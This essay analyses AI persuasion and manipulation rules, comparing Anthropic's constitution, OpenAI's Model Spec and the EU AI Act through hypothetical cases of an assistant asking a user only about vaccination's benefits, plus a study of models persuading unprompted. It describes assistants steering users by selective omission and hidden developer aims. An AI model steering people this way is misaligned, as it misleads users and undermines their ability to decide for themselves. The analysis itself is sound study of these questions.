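Anthropic wants Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it mustn't exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Suppose Dana's assistant runs on Claude. It makes no appeal itself, but its question leads Dana to appeal to her own self-interest, by citing her lost week of work, and to her own emotions, by citing her father's lungs. Both appeals are relevant, but the first may be inaccurate because she may not have had flu, and the assistant doesn't check whether she did in either conversation.

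The one-sided question exploits a bias if the developer chose it counting on Dana not to notice that a question about benefits brings mostly benefits to mind. Also asking what puts her off removes most of the advantage this gives him.

Anthropic also rules out creating false impressions, including by selectively framing true statements. The assistant says nothing false in either conversation, but if a developer wants Dana to leave the one-sided conversation thinking she has considered everything, the developer is using Claude to mislead her.

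Finally, Anthropic treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. It is hard to say what comfort means for a language model, but we can apply the rule by writing out the disclosure. After the two-sided conversation, the assistant could say, "My developer wants more people vaccinated, but I asked you for both sides so that you could decide." After the one-sided conversation, it would have to say, "My developer wants more people vaccinated, so I didn't ask what was putting you off," which sounds like an admission of wrongdoing. Together, these rules count against the one-sided conversation and allow the two-sided one.

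The disclosure rule has a gap, because a model can only disclose information it has. If the developer who tested forty opening lines gives Claude the winning question without explanation, Claude might be quite comfortable disclosing that the developer told it to ask the question, which is all the information it has.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. The current edition, released on October 29, 2026, is organised around five values, including human agency, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

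An older rule is closest to Dana's case. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 edition, says that models should help people make their own best decisions, partly by "avoiding steering users with an agenda". Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that this edition ruled out steering by selective emphasis or omission, and pretending to be neutral to hide an agenda. The one-sided conversation looks like steering by omission. Dana also never asked the model to take a side. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that under the current edition the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

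However, the agenda here is the developer's, not the model's. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) includes a commitment that responses should benefit the user rather than maximise revenue or time on the site. This commitment mostly restrains OpenAI. A developer who builds an app on OpenAI's models can give them his own goals, and his instructions outrank the user's. Most of the rules are defaults he can change.

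A developer can't change all of OpenAI's rules. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) says it won't allow anyone to use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the current edition with the previous one and found these prohibitions unchanged. So a developer who switches off the default of objectivity may use the one-sided question only if it isn't manipulation, and philosophers don't agree on what manipulation is.

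OpenAI gives developers this much freedom partly because it expects those with overly restrictive rules to lose customers. That expectation is reasonable when users can see the restriction. If an assistant refuses to discuss vaccines, Dana will try another one, but she is much less likely to leave because of a question it didn't ask. OpenAI points out that users may not see the developer's instructions and may not share the developer's goals. It promises transparency about the important rules behind ChatGPT's behaviour but only encourages outside developers to offer the same, so Dana may learn less about an assistant's aims in a vaccination campaign's app than in ChatGPT.

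The current edition's guidance on helping people reflect, which Mowshowitz also quotes, says the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and can raise these with her. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". Under this guidance, the assistant's first question is fine, since Dana may well have overlooked the risk to her father. The problem is that the assistant asks only that question. A developer who leaves out the second question because he is sure Dana would choose vaccination anyway is treating his prediction as her decision. In the two-sided conversation, the assistant leaves the decision to her.

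OpenAI's example is a user who might regret sending an angry email. Helping him reflect will be rather one-sided, because he already knows why he is angry. But in writing the email he has shown the model his reasons for sending it, whereas Dana hasn't told the assistant what puts her off.

### Why a stop-smoking coach may ask one-sided questions

Suppose a smoker called Tom downloads an app labelled as a stop-smoking coach. It asks him what would be good about quitting and never asks what he enjoys about cigarettes. This is the same kind of questioning as in Dana's first conversation, but both companies' rules restrict it much less here.

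One reason is that the label discloses the aim before the first question. If the coach said, "I'm asking about the benefits because I'm here to help you quit," it would probably tell Tom nothing new. He is also unlikely to think that he has heard both sides. Another reason is that by opening the app, Tom has more or less asked the model to take a side. OpenAI distinguishes defaults that someone must override explicitly from weaker ones that context can override. In its example of the weaker kind, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing. Similarly, a smoker who opens a stop-smoking coach has implicitly permitted questions that favour quitting. Where a default needs an explicit override, the developer can write one into his instructions.

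Tom's permission covers only what is on the label. If the coach's maker also sells nicotine gum and the coach asks Tom what he would like about that brand, he is in the same position as Dana. He can withdraw the permission by saying that he hasn't decided whether to quit and wants to think it over. If Tom's employer makes him use the app, the label is a weaker defence, because he knows the app's aim but never chose it.

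A general assistant has no such label, and Dana only mentioned her vaccination in passing. The developer could make the one-sided question more acceptable by having the assistant say, "I'm set up to encourage vaccination. Can I ask what good it might do you?" This wouldn't make her thinking more balanced, but she could decline or ask for the other side.

Anthropic says it wrote the constitution for its general-access models and that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. That exception probably wouldn't affect Tom, since a developer can build a stop-smoking coach by giving instructions to a general-access Claude model.

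### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act is much narrower than either company's rules. Its ban applies only if every condition in the table holds. Lawmakers adopted the Act in 2024, and the article has applied since February 2025. The European Commission published guidelines on interpreting the article that same month, but they aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over its interpretation.

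| Condition | One-sided conversation | Two-sided conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Arguable | Unlikely |
| Their aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision | Arguable | No |
| The person makes a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made | Possible | Unlikely |
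| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | No | No |

On the first condition, Dana can see every question, so nothing is subliminal, and the assistant tells her nothing false. The remaining question is whether its techniques are manipulative. The guidelines contrast manipulation with persuasion, in which a system explains its objectives, gives relevant and accurate information and supports people's ability to judge for themselves. The assistant doesn't explain its objectives in either conversation, but it supports Dana's judgement much better in the second. The developer can't clear himself just by saying he never intended to manipulate anyone, because the guidelines also cover systems that learn manipulative techniques by themselves.

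The second condition is harder to assess. Dana already had the information she needed about the sore arm and the bus, but the assistant's questions helped keep it out of her decision.

The third condition requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which is usually hard to establish for one person. It is easier when the developer has tested forty opening lines, because his records would show how many more people booked after the winning question than after a neutral one. They wouldn't prove that the question changed Dana's decision, but they would be strong evidence that it changed some people's decisions.

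The law allows both of Dana's conversations, because a sore arm and a wasted day aren't significant harm. Suppose a lender's assistant asks a woman who is already deep in debt, "What would you do with the money?" She says she would fix her car and visit her sister, and she takes out a loan she can't repay. Every reason is her own, so the lender passes the boldest version of the own-reasons test. But the fourth condition, significant harm, may well hold here, and a court would have to consider seriously whether the other three do too.

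The guidelines discuss a case very like Tom's, in which a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to live more healthily and give up habits such as smoking. They conclude that the chatbot isn't likely to cause significant harm, because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort of quitting. So a coach that influenced smokers secretly could also fall outside this article's ban, even though being openly labelled makes a big difference under the companies' rules.

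The maximum fine for violating Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company, so lawmakers had good reason to reserve it for serious harm. The fact that Article 5 permits the one-sided conversation is therefore very weak evidence that the conversation treats Dana well.

### What a disclosure rule catches

A rule about disclosure covers hidden aims, which the boldest version of the own-reasons test does not consider. The debating organiser who secretly fixes the draw would hardly be comfortable telling the debaters about it, although every argument they made was their own. The same goes for a company that pays to have its wine suggested, or a developer who has his assistant leave out every objection.

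The rule misses influence that is open but doesn't work through the person's reasons. Suppose a vaccination campaign's app states its purpose to Dana, then messages her every morning until she books. The campaign has hidden nothing, but if Dana books only to stop the messages, she can't give a reason for being vaccinated. The influence therefore fails the version of the own-reasons test that requires it to work through reasons she would state. An assistant also fails that version if it openly tells her to go and she goes because she assumes it knows best. That may be too strict, since people are often right to take a doctor's word for something they couldn't explain themselves.

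The result of applying a disclosure rule also depends on who would be disclosing. Someone who thinks nothing could count against vaccination might be happy to admit that he left out Dana's objections. Asking whether Dana would endorse the process in hindsight avoids that problem but has others.

### How often assistants persuade unasked

Dana's assistant had a developer who wanted something from her, but in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined what models do when nobody has told them to persuade. They turned 40 Reddit posts about mental health, marketing, politics and general knowledge into opening questions, then simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A language model played the users in 15 styles, ranging from argumentative to emotional, and another model labelled the persuasive techniques in each reply.

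Even with no instruction to persuade, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasion technique. Logical appeal was the most common, appearing in 69% of replies, followed by framing in 34%. Of 372 popular human comments on the same posts, 63% contained a persuasion technique.

The figure for the models is less alarming than it sounds, partly because "logical appeal" includes explaining step by step how nicotine patches work. Most people want that from an assistant, and Anthropic counts sound argument as a legitimate means of influence. Poungpeth and colleagues note that a reply containing a technique isn't necessarily persuasive. The labels are also rough. In a check against two human experts, at least one expert had also marked only 58% of the techniques the labelling model named. The five models are all more than a year old, and real users may behave differently from simulated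 ones.

The techniques include drawing out people's own reasons, which is labelled "reflective thinking". In the example that the researchers gave the labelling model, an assistant asks a smoker what is making them think about quitting now, or what has held them back before. The label covers both one-sided and two-sided questions. Reflective thinking was the third most common technique, in about 21% of the models' replies compared with about 3% of the human comments, and it was even more common in conversations about mental health.

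When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, reflective thinking fell from 21.3% to 3.7% of replies, while logical appeal and framing became more common. This somewhat supports the modest version of the own-reasons test, on which eliciting reasons is only a sign of respect. If we take the figures at face value, a model with no instruction to persuade is about 5.8 times as likely to ask for someone's reasons. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the model had or hadn't been given that instruction should, after getting such a reply, be about 85% confident that it hadn't.

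But the sign is less reliable when the instructions are subtler. The researchers told the models to convince users that their answers were correct, which is practically a request for arguments. Dana's developer could instead write, "Get people to tell you why they want the vaccination," and her assistant would ask for her reasons in every conversation.
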